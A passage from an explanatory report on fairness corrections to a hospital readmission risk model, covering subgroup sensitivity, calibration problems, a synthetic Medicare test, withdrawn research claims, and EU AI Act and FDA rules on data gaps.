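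After the corrections, the shares of patients the model flagged in each racial group became more similar, but its sensitivity became less equal across groups. An auditor who looked only at those shares would have concluded that the corrections made the model fairer. For a patient who is about to be readmitted, sensitivity matters more. Both changes are uncertain, because some racial groups had few readmissions and the confidence intervals overlap.

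The better Brier score means little here, because both models did much worse than simply giving every patient the average risk of 11%, which would score about 0.10 (lower is better). This is probably because their training gave readmissions extra weight, which pushed the predicted risks too high. The models might still rank patients usefully, but a doctor should not read their outputs as probabilities.

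In a second test, on artificial Medicare claims, the corrections did not improve fairness by either measure. The difference in the share of patients flagged rose from 69 to 73 percentage points. The researchers also tried using the corrected model only for the 1% of records with unusual features, such as many missing values, and the ordinary model for the rest. The results were almost the same as with the ordinary model alone.

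The researchers never ran two of the planned stages because they no longer had the settings for detecting substitutes for race, and the hospital data lacked the dates needed to study changes over time. They withdrew their earlier claims that the workflow improved both accuracy and fairness, including a figure for how much the weighting had helped. Withdrawing these claims makes the published results more trustworthy, but the results provide little evidence that the corrections work. The researchers also introduced the two additions together, so it is impossible to tell which caused the changes.

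None of the completed steps checked the readmission labels against another source. If some patients were readmitted to a hospital outside the dataset, the workflow would have counted them as having stayed well, which is the same problem as in groups A and B.

### Legal duties on data gaps

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and identify relevant data gaps and ways to address them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's purpose. These duties are not yet in force in December 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment left them unchanged but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems. The deadline is August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety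 rules, which may include many medical devices. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly bought the EU more time. In the United States, some clinical decision software is exempt from medical device rules if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In nonbinding 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration advised developers of such software to show clinicians when input data are missing or corrupted.
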